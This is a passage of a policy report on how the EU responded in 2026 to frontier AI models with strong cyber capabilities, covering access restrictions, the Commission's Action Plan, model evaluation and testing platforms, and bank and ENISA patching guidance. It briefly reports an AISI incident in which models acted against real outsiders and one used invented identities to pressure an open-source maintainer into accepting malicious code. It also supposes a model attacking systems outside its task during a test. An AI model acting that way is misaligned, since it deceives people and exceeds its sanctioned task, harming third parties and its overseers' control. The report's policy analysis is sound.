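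Private investment in European developers is also small. Mistral, the best known of them, announced about €1.7 billion in new investment in September 2025, at a valuation of nearly €12 billion (ABP Live, *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse*). Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

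The proposed equity fund is meant to narrow this gap. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reported from the Paris summit that the Commission was still working on the fund in December. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued at the summit that Europe should invest where dependence is most dangerous, because both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year.

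### Is it cheaper to negotiate?

One objection to a European frontier model is that Europe can get access to American ones for much less. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* said during the June suspension that access would probably return, because the order also kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from the models they were developing. Access returned within the month. The article also argued that other models were good enough for most of the European economy.

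However, the article made an exception for some cyber defence, the use that European authorities were most worried about. Access to one model also does not guarantee access to the next. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, ENISA had Mythos 5 by September but not the newer Mythos 5.1, which even AISI had not received before release.

A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that mid-sized countries negotiate guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This is sensible, because in June the American government had made no promise to its allies about these models and could cut them off with a letter to one company. A guarantee would give Washington more to lose by cutting them off, though it could still break the guarantee in a crisis. The EU has something to offer in return, since the Dutch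 company ASML is the largest supplier of the machines that print advanced computer chips.

A European model would not end the dependence either. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued in July that Europe's dependence lies mainly in the infrastructure behind the models, Bertuzzi reported. For example, one of the new laboratory's founding partners is the American chip maker AMD. The US government has long used export controls on chips, with a firmer legal basis than it had for Fable 5, and it could withhold hardware to stop a European frontier project.

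### Is it enough to wait for open models?

The other objection is that open-weight models soon catch up. AISI estimated in July that they were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, open-weight models can handle tasks a little more than a third to just over half as long as closed models can. That is a handicap in a long attack or a difficult repair, but it may not matter for routine searches for flaws.

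Open models are also the best protection against another loss of access like the one in June. Neither Anthropic nor the US government can withdraw a model that a European agency has downloaded, and the agency can use it without sending its code abroad. The agency does need enough computing power to run the model, which is a good reason for the Commission to set a date for its plan to provide that power.

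AISI's estimate implies that if European developers' best model is more than seven months behind the American leaders, it will be worse at cyber tasks than models that anyone can download for free. It could still be worth having for defence work or for languages that other developers neglect, but cybersecurity alone would hardly justify spending hundreds of billions of euros on it. The Commission's broader argument, that the whole economy will depend on frontier AI, is stronger.

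Waiting for open models has risks too. Both models behind AISI's estimate are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing new ones. The gap could also widen if American companies withheld their best models for longer. Criminals can download an open model on the same day as defenders, so Europeans who wait for one give up the head start that structured access is supposed to provide.

### What a restriction can achieve in a few months

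The same gap limits what any restriction on closed models can achieve. Suppose Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from every criminal, with no leaks and no one bypassing its safeguards. If open models were 4 to 7 months behind, criminals would first be able to download an equally capable one sometime between October 2026 and January 2027. After that, the restriction would mainly inconvenience defenders who had relied on getting Mythos 5.

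A few months can still be useful, because an organisation that needs 30 to 60 days to install a fix could complete at least two rounds of repairs in that time. But the time only helps if defenders have the model or its findings. The June order kept the models from foreign defenders and, for the first two weeks, from American ones too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis.

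The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model has the same limit, because it does not reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. If EUROPA's open-source model ever matched the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5, European defenders could rely on it whatever Washington decided, but the Commission could not stop attackers from using copies they had already downloaded.

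## July 2026: the Commission's plan for evaluating, accessing and testing models

The Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence in Strasbourg on 7 July 2026. The plan is a communication, a non-binding statement of policy, so it creates no new duties for AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure or member states. Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it and that the Commission would focus on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

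The Commission's plan came a week after the American government withdrew its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It consists of nine key actions in three "pillars". The first pillar addresses the spring's access disputes through an EU capacity for evaluating models, a Blueprint for structured access to them, and a platform for testing them on defensive work. The second covers patching and open-source software, and the third covers European models.

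### An evaluator inside the EU

The Code of Practice requires providers to bring in independent evaluators, but most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, so European rules depend heavily on foreign expertise. The European Commission considers it urgent to have some of that expertise in the EU. It plans to launch a call for an "EU evaluation capacity", in which organisations will compete to do the publicly funded work. The winner must be able to evaluate models' cyber capabilities and may also cover other dangers, such as the misuse of biotechnology.

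The Commission has not said whether "capacity" means a new institute, a group of existing laboratories or a contract with a company. It has not announced a budget or staffing level either.

The evaluators would examine an unreleased model to measure what it can do and check whether the provider's safeguards work. The provider would use their findings to decide whether to release the model and with what protection. If the provider has signed the Code, the AI Office would also receive the findings. The Commission also expects the evaluators to give early warning of new risks, but has not explained who would receive the warnings.

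The evaluators would have no power to approve or reject a model. The provider would decide on its release, and the AI Office would judge whether the provider had complied with the law. The Commission states that the evaluation capacity will not be a "conformity assessment body", the type of organisation that must certify some products, such as many medical devices, before they can go on sale in the EU.

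Providers would also be free to choose another evaluator, such as the UK's AISI. Like AISI, the European evaluators would have no regulatory power, but the Commission wants their work to support the AI Office, which may deter some companies. Choosing AISI would not necessarily keep an unwelcome result from the AI Office, however, because the Code's rule on external reports makes no exception for foreign evaluators. A European evaluator would probably win more business by testing quickly and competently than by promising discretion.

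The Commission will also propose criteria for third-party evaluators under the Code, whose existing requirements leave room for disagreement about how much expertise or independence is enough. If the criteria are too loose, a provider could hire an evaluator that is unlikely to find anything. The Code also exempts providers that searched for a suitable evaluator and found none, and more providers will be able to use this exemption if the criteria are so strict that few evaluators qualify. A publicly funded evaluator that clearly met the criteria would make the exemption much harder to use, at least if it had time to take on every provider that asked.

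The Commission gave a date of 2027 for the evaluation capacity but set no deadline for the criteria. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026), an American policy organisation, expects the criteria by 2027.

### A Blueprint for access

By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA are supposed to write a European Blueprint for structured access, which is guidance for providers that restrict access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Commission accepts that a provider may have good safety reasons for doing so, but wants clear criteria for giving Europeans access.

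The European Commission wants the Blueprint to set separate access criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. It should also contain security conditions, a procedure for granting access and a plan for the sudden loss of a model. The Blueprint adds no obligations, so the provider still chooses its users.

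Under the Blueprint, providers would give early information about programmes that offer restricted models to selected users. An Austrian electricity grid operator that wanted to use a model like Mythos 5 to look for flaws in the software that controls its substations, for example, would first have to learn that the model exists and that the provider is accepting users. Outsiders heard about Project Glasswing only when Anthropic announced it, with the launch partners already in place. The Commission has not decided how early providers would give the information, or whether it would go to ENISA, national authorities or possible users. American officials can now help to choose a model's first users, so a notice that reached Europe after their talks with the provider might come too late to influence the list.

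The operator then has to show that it is eligible. An electricity grid or a hospital group should count as critical infrastructure, because energy and health are among the 11 sectors that the NIS2 Directive treats as highly critical. But the directive also covers seven other sectors, including food, waste and postal services, and Glasswing had only about 200 participants worldwide after its June expansion. National authorities already keep lists of the organisations that the directive covers, which would help to identify applicants but not to choose among them.

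The Blueprint would therefore need a way to rank applicants, which the Commission has not proposed. Anthropic's criterion for Glasswing was the damage an attack could cause, which favoured organisations with users worldwide. Austria's grid operator would rank low by that measure because the country has about nine million inhabitants, although a long blackout would be a national disaster. A European ranking could instead consider how much a country depends on an organisation and whether anyone could replace its services.

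On security, the Commission has so far said only that access must not create "undue risk". The operator might have to run the model from separate computers, check the staff who use it and keep logs. Pisonero Hernández reported on ENISA's talks with Anthropic about secure access. Few operators have the staff to negotiate such terms with an AI company themselves, so a common standard would be useful.

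Strict conditions could shut out the organisations that most need help. A hospital group with three security specialists and many old computers has more flaws to find than a large grid operator, but also more ways to lose control of its access to the model. A cybersecurity company could instead hold the access and examine the hospitals' systems for them. Cybersecurity companies are among the applicants the Commission has in mind, though it has not said whether they could use a model on behalf of clients.

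The operator also needs somewhere to apply. The Commission promises a "mechanism to streamline the provision of access", which could range from a standard form to an office at ENISA that checks applicants and recommends them to the provider. An office would save much more work, because with a standard form Anthropic would still have to check every applicant itself. Anthropic has few ways to vet an Austrian grid operator, but ENISA can ask the Austrian authorities.

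In either case, Anthropic could turn the operator down. The Commission wants access "without undue delay", but it has mentioned no deadline for an answer, no duty to explain a refusal and no right of appeal.

If the operator gets the model, it should share what it learns with other European organisations that have access to the same one. This could be very useful, because grid operators in several countries may run the same substation software. But a list of unrepaired flaws would also help a saboteur, and the manufacturer needs time to fix them. The Commission has not yet worked out what users should share, and when.

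Finally, the operator could lose access to the model. The Blueprint should include contingency measures for cases where a provider or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access, as happened in June, but the Commission has not listed any. No European measure could restore access, so to continue repairs the operator would need a substitute, probably an open-weight model, and its own records of the flaws it had found.

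The Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which several governments or organisations buy access together. This could lower the price for small users and give buyers more influence over the contract, such as the ability to secure a notice period before the provider withdraws the model. Joint procurement would not have protected them in June, when paying customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

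### A place to try the models

Under the plan, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) will organise a secure testing platform, also by the end of 2026, so that a grid operator, for example, does not have to try out a new model on the live grid. CERT-EU, the EU police agency Europol, authorities for individual sectors and the member states are to help. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the platform is meant for sectors such as finance, energy, health, transport and public administration.

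The tests will take place in cyber ranges like AISI's. The Commission prefers to extend existing ranges and plans new ones only for sectors that have none. It may upgrade a platform that the JRC runs. Companies can contribute their own simulated networks and may receive combined results from relevant tests in return.

The participants bring their own access keys, which are codes the provider uses to identify who is sending a request and whom to bill. Each pays its own costs, uses its own tools and is responsible for its methods, but all follow the same security and confidentiality rules. ENISA, in coordination with the JRC, decides who may use the platform and combines the results.

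The grid operator could, for instance, have the model monitor a simulated control room during an attack, and measure how soon it detected the intruder and how many false alarms it raised. The operator could then ask the model to repair a flaw and check that the simulated substation still worked. The operator would use the results to decide whether to trust the model with its real systems. ENISA could draw on results from many participants when it advises organisations that never used the platform.

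This arrangement keeps the platform cheap for the EU, but it also means the platform does not supply restricted models. If Anthropic refuses to give the operator a key for Mythos 5, the operator cannot test it. The platform will therefore be most useful at first for models that anyone can buy or download, unless the Blueprint persuades providers to give more Europeans access.

Letting participants choose their tools and methods will also make the results harder to combine. If two hospitals test the same model and one gets twice as many false alarms, the cause could be the instructions given to the model, the hospital's software or the simulated network. ENISA could reduce this problem by asking all participants to run a few common tasks alongside their own.

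The Commission requires that activity in the ranges must not affect real systems, but does not explain how the organisers will ensure this. It wrote the plan before AISI's incident in late July, when models acted against real outsiders. The organisers cannot disconnect everything, because a model that the participant reaches with an access key usually runs on the provider's computers. The test therefore needs at least one outside connection, which the organisers would have to keep separate from the simulated network.

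### Evaluating a danger and testing a tool

The Commission distinguishes between evaluating a model for the AI Act and testing it for defensive use. It considers that the two need different skills and resources.

| | Evaluation for the AI Act | Test for defensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What risks does the model pose, and do the provider's safeguards reduce them? | Does the model perform a particular security task well enough? |
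| Place under the plan | EU evaluation capacity | Platform of ENISA and the JRC |
| Main users | Providers and the AI Office | Operators and public authorities |
| Decision it informs | Whether the provider has controlled the risks | Whether an organisation should use the model |

Strict filters like Fable 5's are a strength in a risk evaluation, as long as attackers cannot get around them. They can count as a weakness in a defensive test, because they may make the model useless to a hospital that wants help with a repair.

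Evaluators also need a version of the model with its filters off, whereas an operator learns more from testing the version it would use. A model that does well on the platform may therefore still be unsafe to release, and one that carries out a successful attack in an evaluation may not write reliable patches.

The distinction is less clear in ENISA's own work. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reported in October that the agency was testing how well models from the French company Mistral could find, fix and exploit flaws. Defenders use exploits too, but testing how well a model writes them also indicates how much it could help a criminal.

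The platform could produce such evidence by accident. For example, the grid operator's model might begin to attack a system outside its task during a defensive exercise. The AI Office would want to know, but the plan has no procedure for passing it findings from the platform, and the platform's confidentiality rules might prevent disclosure. An exception for serious safety findings would solve this without turning every defensive test into an inspection of the provider.

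### Recommendations and goodwill

Bertuzzi reported that unnamed critics saw the plan as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork instead of solving complicated problems. He himself thought the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies.

The Commission does not seem to have replied to the critics directly. Virkkunen came closest at the launch, when she said that the EU "has strong foundations in place" and should use its existing laws, networks and capabilities. This is a good answer on evaluation, because the duty to evaluate models already exists. The EU mainly lacks people who can do the testing, and it does not need another law to hire them.

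The plan is much weaker on access. No existing EU law entitles a grid operator to use a restricted model for its own defence. The Commission tries to connect the Blueprint to the Code, which lists staged access among its examples of safeguards. But the AI Act requires providers to limit a model's risks, not to share its benefits, and a provider can limit the risk of misuse in Europe very effectively by giving no Europeans access. The Blueprint could help a willing provider give Europeans access safely, but the Code gives a reluctant provider no reason to do so.

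Such a provider might still have commercial and political reasons to give access. The EU has about 450 million people, and its governments and companies are valuable customers. In 2026, companies voluntarily gave some access without a Blueprint, but they decided when to give it and who received it.

A law requiring providers to give qualified European defenders access to their models would give the grid operator an enforceable right. It would also take a long time to pass. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to adoption, while open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months. A provider could avoid the obligation by keeping its model off the EU market, and the law would not bind the American government. Guidance was probably the right choice for a problem that changes this fast, but it is easier to criticise the Commission for giving itself almost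 six months to write it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries instead that Europe's procedures might duplicate those of partners such as the United States. AI companies would then have to go through several evaluation and access processes with inconsistent requirements, and defenders might get the models later. The G7 countries discussed a common framework for "trusted partners" at their June summit in France, but had announced no concrete progress by the time of the Center's July analysis.

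This risk is real for evaluations, since a thorough one takes weeks and companies want to release their models quickly. A European procedure for access could save work by replacing separate requests from 27 member states, but only if national authorities accept it instead of continuing to negotiate on their own, as some had begun to do with OpenAI.

### How far the work had got by December

The testing platform has made the most visible progress. In October, ENISA and the JRC were building it and still expected to have it ready by the end of the year (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). It seems not to have launched publicly by early December.

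ENISA and the JRC had already started testing models. Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, told POLITICO that the agency was testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models. It also had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The JRC was studying the abilities, limits and risks of Chinese, American and European systems. It ran the Chinese models on its own secure computers and had not asked their developers for special access or licences. A Commission official said safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests, so the tests cannot replace a cyber evaluation.

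Open-weight models are a sensible place to start testing because operators and criminals can both use them regardless of what happens to the Blueprint. The results can therefore help in judging both how useful the models are to operators and how much they could help criminals.

The Blueprint was due in the same quarter, but no draft or public consultation seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission and ENISA may have been consulting providers in private. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have developed their own procedures for admitting security professionals. The companies would more easily accept a Blueprint that builds on these procedures, while a different approach would have to offer them some advantage, such as having ENISA check applicants.

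The European Commission expected the evaluation capacity to be operational in 2027, according to its press release, but a factsheet from the European Commission (2026) appears to give 2027 as the date for launching the call. If both are correct, the Commission would have to launch the call, choose a winner and have the evaluators at work within twelve months.

ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the AI Office has set up a consortium of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. Capgemini will model the risks of cyber offence, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand. ITPro suggests that this could lead to mandatory audits before release, but the Action Plan does not provide for them.

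The consortium works for the regulator, whereas the planned evaluators would also serve providers. The consortium could still give the AI Office some technical support before the new capacity is ready. By then, the evaluators will have much stronger models to test. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about 14-fold between the plan's publication and the end of 2027.

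## Preparing banks, critical infrastructure and software makers

Much of Europe's response in 2026 consisted of getting banks, hospitals, network operators and software makers to install software fixes faster. Any organisation that runs software can try to do this without permission from Anthropic or the US government, whereas most European organisations will never use a restricted model like Mythos 5. The Commission also does not expect its new evaluators to start work before 2027.

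### How long a flaw stays open

An organisation's exposure to a flaw is roughly the number of days it takes to install the fix minus the number of days an attacker needs to write a working exploit. Both counts start when the developer publishes the flaw and its fix. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Time-to-patch | Attacker's time to a working exploit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | 10 days |
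| 30 days | 1 day | 29 days |
| 11 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| 30 days | 7 days before publication | 37 days |

A firm that always patches in 30 days is exposed for almost three times as long when attackers speed up from 20 days to one. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to patch in 11 days. In the last row, the attacker has the exploit a week before the fix exists, so even a firm that patched on the first day would have been exposed for seven days.

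The formula measures only the opportunity for an attack. An exposed firm comes to no harm if nobody attacks it or its other defences hold. The formula also covers only one flaw at a time, whereas models are increasing the number of flaws a firm has to fix.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, states in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that frontier models can now write an exploit in minutes or hours, while human experts used to need days or weeks. ENISA (2026) repeats an industry estimate that attackers can build an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw within 15 minutes. Security companies have an interest in alarming figures, and 15 minutes describes attackers at their fastest. But a firm that takes 30 days to patch is exposed for about that long whether the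 exploit takes 15 minutes or a day, and its patching time is the part it can control.

### What the ECB asked of banks

In May, large American banks with early access to Mythos Preview were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found, according to Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Banks in the euro area had no access. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told them their lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), an interview of 13 May.

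Elderson wanted banks to search their systems with the AI tools they already had. He also wanted them to fix minor flaws right away instead of in a later round of updates, because Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. He suggested that banks without access to the model could learn from what banks with access were now treating as urgent.

In a speech in Zurich on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) said that no cyberattack had yet threatened the survival of a major bank, and credited years of preparation. In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would cope with a severe cyberattack, and examined 28 of them in more depth. Two years later, the banks had dealt with almost three quarters of the weaknesses it found, which left more than a quarter open in one of the most closely supervised industries in Europe. Elderson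 said the banks had to move much faster.

One of his examples shows why a bank's financial strength does not protect it from cyberattacks. In 2023 criminals used ransomware to attack the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The bank had plenty of money but could not settle its trades in US government bonds in the normal way, so it reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with the settlement details on a USB stick.

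The ECB's formal request followed on 7 July, in a letter to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with measures, deadlines, resources and the people responsible. Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, asked banks to focus first on faster patching, better detection of attacks, and checks on their technology suppliers. In the longer term, she asked them to replace systems that no longer receive updates, divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and practise recovering from an attack.

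In her letter, Buch was more selective than Elderson was in his interview. She recommended that banks start with systems that can be reached from the internet, then move on to cloud services and internal systems, giving most attention to the critical ones. This seems the better advice for a bank with more flaws than its staff can fix, because treating every flaw as urgent leaves no way of deciding what to fix first. It means some minor flaws will stay open for a while.

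Installing fixes faster can also cause outages. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including at financial firms. Banks test fixes before installing them to avoid such failures. The ESRB warned that if too many critical fixes arrive at once, a bank may have to choose between staying exposed and testing less. Asked about this conflict, an ECB spokesperson said that banks would have to find a balance and rethink how much risk they accept, according to American Banker's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. This leaves the decision to the banks, but the ECB could hardly make it for them, since a public website and a payment system need different amounts of testing.

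AFME's *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter from a lobby group for banks, welcomed the ECB's offer of temporary relief from supervisory work in May. Buch later gave banks some time by postponing the ECB's annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. Specialists who would have filled in forms can spend that time on repairs, but the ECB will have older information about the banks at a time when it considers the risk to be growing.

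The ECB's supervisors will discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB will also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Buch did not promise to publish the conclusions, so outsiders may never learn whether banks have become faster at patching.

### The other financial supervisors

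The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on the same day as the ECB's letter. It expects attackers to benefit from frontier models sooner than defenders, who will gain gradually over the next few years. It is also worried about differences between financial firms. A small bank has to pay for much of the same security as a large one but has fewer customers to spread the cost over. An attack on the weakest firm can spread to others through shared suppliers and payment systems.

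The ECB's letter did not go to small banks, insurers or investment firms. National authorities supervise most of these, and the three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets try to keep national supervision consistent. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the three backed the ESRB's warning and are working with the national authorities to clarify what they expect of firms under existing rules. This is less definite than the ECB's request, which had a deadline.

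The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience in May, two months before the ECB's letter. British guidance for individual firms followed in June. Buch included both in a reading list for euro area banks, along with advice from Britain's NCSC on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave". Banks that operate in both London and Frankfurt should therefore at least get compatible advice.

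### What the three laws require

The supervisors made these demands without asking for new legislation. The ECB relied on DORA, one of three EU laws that require organisations to deal with software flaws.

| | DORA | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | Makers of software and connected devices |
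| Start | January 2025 | Through national laws, due by October 2024 | Reporting since 11 September 2026; other main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Dealing with flaws | Scan important systems weekly; set deadlines for installing fixes | Handle flaws with measures proportionate to the risk | Repair flaws without delay and provide security updates |
| First report to authorities | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and 24 hours of noticing it | Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or a severe incident |

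None of these laws sets a general deadline for patching. Under DORA's detailed rules, a bank sets its own deadlines and must have a procedure for when it misses them. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but a week may be far too long for a firewall and too short for a power station's control system, which the operator can only restart during planned maintenance. The flexible wording also lets a supervisor decide that taking 60 days to patch was acceptable in 2024 but no longer is.

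Under DORA, supervisors can also require important financial firms to hire testers who imitate real attackers on live systems, and the European authorities can inspect the technology suppliers that the sector depends on most. These powers matter more as attacks get faster, because a bank cannot patch a cloud provider's computers. Banks remain fully accountable for the services they outsource, and Buch told them to require faster emergency fixes in their supplier contracts.

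The newest duty, which has applied since 11 September 2026, is on manufacturers. A company that learns of an attacker exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA through the Single Reporting Platform. The duty also covers products sold before the law applied.

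If the duty had been in force in the spring, companies selling affected versions of Linux in the EU would have had to report Copy Fail within a day of learning that attackers were using it. Those reports would have added little, because the flaw was already public. The duty should help more with zero-days, which may be known only to the attacker and the manufacturer. Once the manufacturer reports one, the authorities can warn hospitals and power companies to disconnect or watch the product until a fix is ready.

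Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that a model has found but nobody has exploited, although they can do so voluntarily. This limit excludes thousands of such findings, but it also means that the law requires no warning until at least one attacker has written a working exploit.

### Advice from CERT-EU and ENISA

On 21 April, CERT-EU had advised defenders to adapt without waiting for Mythos Preview, advice that the ECB and ENISA later cited. CERT-EU's report on 2025 also supports the ECB's priorities for repairs. CERT-EU responded to nine significant incidents that year, and attackers had exploited software flaws in seven of them. Two of the seven involved zero-days, flaws exploited before a patch exists, so faster patching could have prevented at most five. Attackers did the most damage by getting in through edge devices, such as firewalls and the equipment that connects staff working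 from home, and CERT-EU advised organisations to patch these first.

ENISA published its own advice on 7 July. It had a first draft by 4 May and shared a version with national response teams on 8 May, but took another two months to publish, partly because it was consulting those teams, industry and open-source developers. The consultation probably made the advice more practical.

ENISA argues that approval is now often the slowest part of patching. Many large organisations have a board that meets to authorise changes to important systems, and no such board can decide within minutes. ENISA therefore expects that providers of critical services may have to let software install fixes without human approval, accepting some outages to avoid a likely break-in. This is reasonable for office computers and web servers but much riskier for equipment that keeps patients alive or controls a chemical plant.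 ENISA acknowledges that such systems limit how fast operators can patch.

The volume of flaws is the other difficulty. One company told ENISA that it had registered about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. With tools based on frontier AI, the number rose to about 500 a day. ENISA did not name the company or say how serious the flaws were, and one company's figures cannot show the scale of the problem across the industry. Many AI-written reports were worthless early in 2026, but companies told ENISA that more of them now describe real flaws. That is good for security in the long run, but it gives maintainers more work, because they have to repair a real flaw rather than just delete a worthless report.

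ENISA recommends two tools for deciding what to fix first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use a particular flaw. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange is a format in which manufacturers can state whether a flaw in a component affects their product. A hospital could use such a statement to skip a fix it doesn't need. Because the scoring system is trained on past attacks, it may underrate flaws that people used to find too laborious to exploit.

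Organisations also need protection for the days before a fix is available. ENISA advises them to assume that an intruder is already inside, to separate their systems from each other and to watch for unusual activity. It cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that in 75% of breaches the victim's logs contained signs of the intrusion, but these were scattered across different tools and nobody had acted on them. These measures limit what an attacker can do while the organisation is exposed, though they do not shorten that period.

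### The Action Plan's second pillar

The access measures in the European Commission's July plan depend on AI companies cooperating, but the plan's second pillar deals mostly with work that Europeans can do with the models they already have. The Commission says the "immediate challenge" for the EU's security is to fix existing flaws before attackers can exploit them at scale.

One group of measures concerns how software flaws are reported and disclosed. ENISA is supposed to prepare the European vulnerability database and the Single Reporting Platform for many more reports, and to connect them better with national and global databases. Member states should update their rules on coordinated disclosure. The Commission also wants to check whether the international standards for this practice still suit the threat. Researchers often give developers 90 days to prepare a fix before publishing a flaw,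 which makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

The plan also offers some practical help through the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which pays private security companies to be available after major attacks. The Commission encourages member states to convert part of this service into prevention, so that the companies scan networks, test defences and recommend fixes. This would bring in experienced people quickly, but any capacity used this way would not be available if a major attack came.

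The Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign is a separate programme for open-source software. Black Duck, a company that sells tools for checking software, found open-source components in 98% of codebases, and serious flaws in about 80% of the codebases used in critical infrastructure sectors. Volunteers maintain many of these components. ENISA will list the components that critical infrastructure relies on, then match their maintainers with sponsors, such as a government or a power company, that can contribute skilled staff, AI models or tools. It will also compile a catalogue of AI services that help fix flaws.

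The campaign addresses an unfairness, because companies that depend on free components often leave the repairs to a few unpaid people. But participation is voluntary, and a power company gains little by sponsoring a component that its competitors also use. The sponsors' staff would also have to earn the trust of maintainers, who have good reason to be careful with offers of help. In AISI's July incident, a model used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code.

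The EU Grand Challenge on AI-assisted vulnerability remediation belongs to the plan's third pillar but serves the same purpose. It is meant to bring together security and AI companies, researchers, operators and open-source developers to build a system that helps security teams from analysing a flaw to installing the fix. The Commission argues that AI has improved faster at finding flaws than at repairing them, which favours attackers. If that imbalance persists, a repair tool would help defenders more than another tool for finding flaws. Google DeepMind's CodeMender already writes fixes for open-source projects, so the harder and more valuable part would be testing a fix against the particular mix of old and new systems in a hospital or factory.

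| Measure | Date in the plan | What had begun |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI-powered threats | From the third quarter of 2026 | ENISA published its first advice on 7 July |
| Better handling of flaws | From the third quarter of 2026 | Manufacturers' reporting duty applied from 11 September, under the earlier Cyber Resilience Act |
| Pilot of the open-source campaign | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Due by the end of December |
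| Grand Challenge on repairs | None | Announced in July |

ENISA has also published technical advice for manufacturers on delivering updates securely, and for small companies on listing the components in their software. Customers who trust an update mechanism are more likely to leave automatic updates on, and a manufacturer that knows which components its product contains can tell within minutes whether a new flaw affects the product. So far, the second pillar has mostly produced guidance, with fewer actual repairs.

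### Have attacks changed?

On 10 November ENISA published two reports. They provide less evidence of a change in 2026 than Euronews suggested in its headline, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (Euronews, 2026).

The first is a review of the state of cybersecurity in the EU, which ENISA must produce every two years under NIS2 (ENISA, *State of cybersecurity in the EU*). It rates the threat to the EU as "substantial". According to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026), this means that attackers may target organisations directly or reach them through recently discovered flaws, and that serious disruption of important organisations is a realistic possibility. DataGuidance's *EU* notice of the previous review shows that ENISA had already called the threat substantial in December 2024. The rating therefore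 gives no sign of a jump after Mythos Preview, although such a broad category could hide a considerable increase.

The review also gives member states an average score of 71.53 out of 100 on a cybersecurity index. The index measures how mature their policies and capabilities are, so a high score does not mean fewer attacks or faster patching.

ENISA's other report, the Threat Landscape 2026, does examine attacks, but it covers only 2025 and so ends more than three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. EconoTimes reports that ENISA forecast that emerging AI models would appear more often in malicious operations. Ransomware still had the greatest short-term impact. The report is also hard to compare with the previous edition, ENISA (2025), which covered July 2024 to June 2025, because both include the first half of 2025.

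When it presented the reports, ENISA cited frontier AI models and cyber incidents involving refrigeration systems as reasons to share information faster. EconoTimes does not report that ENISA attributed those incidents to AI.

ENISA's data cannot show whether frontier models changed attacks on Europe in 2026. If the agency keeps to calendar years, its figures for 2026 will appear in 2027. Even then, investigators will often be unable to tell whether a model wrote an exploit, because the code may look the same as a person's. The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack on it is easier to measure, and a sharp fall across many flaws would be useful evidence even if nobody could prove that AI played a part in any single case.

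It was still reasonable for the ECB and ENISA to act before such figures existed. AISI's tests had shown what the models could do, and a bank that replaces its outdated systems will be safer even if there are fewer AI attacks than expected.

### Is the existing law enough?

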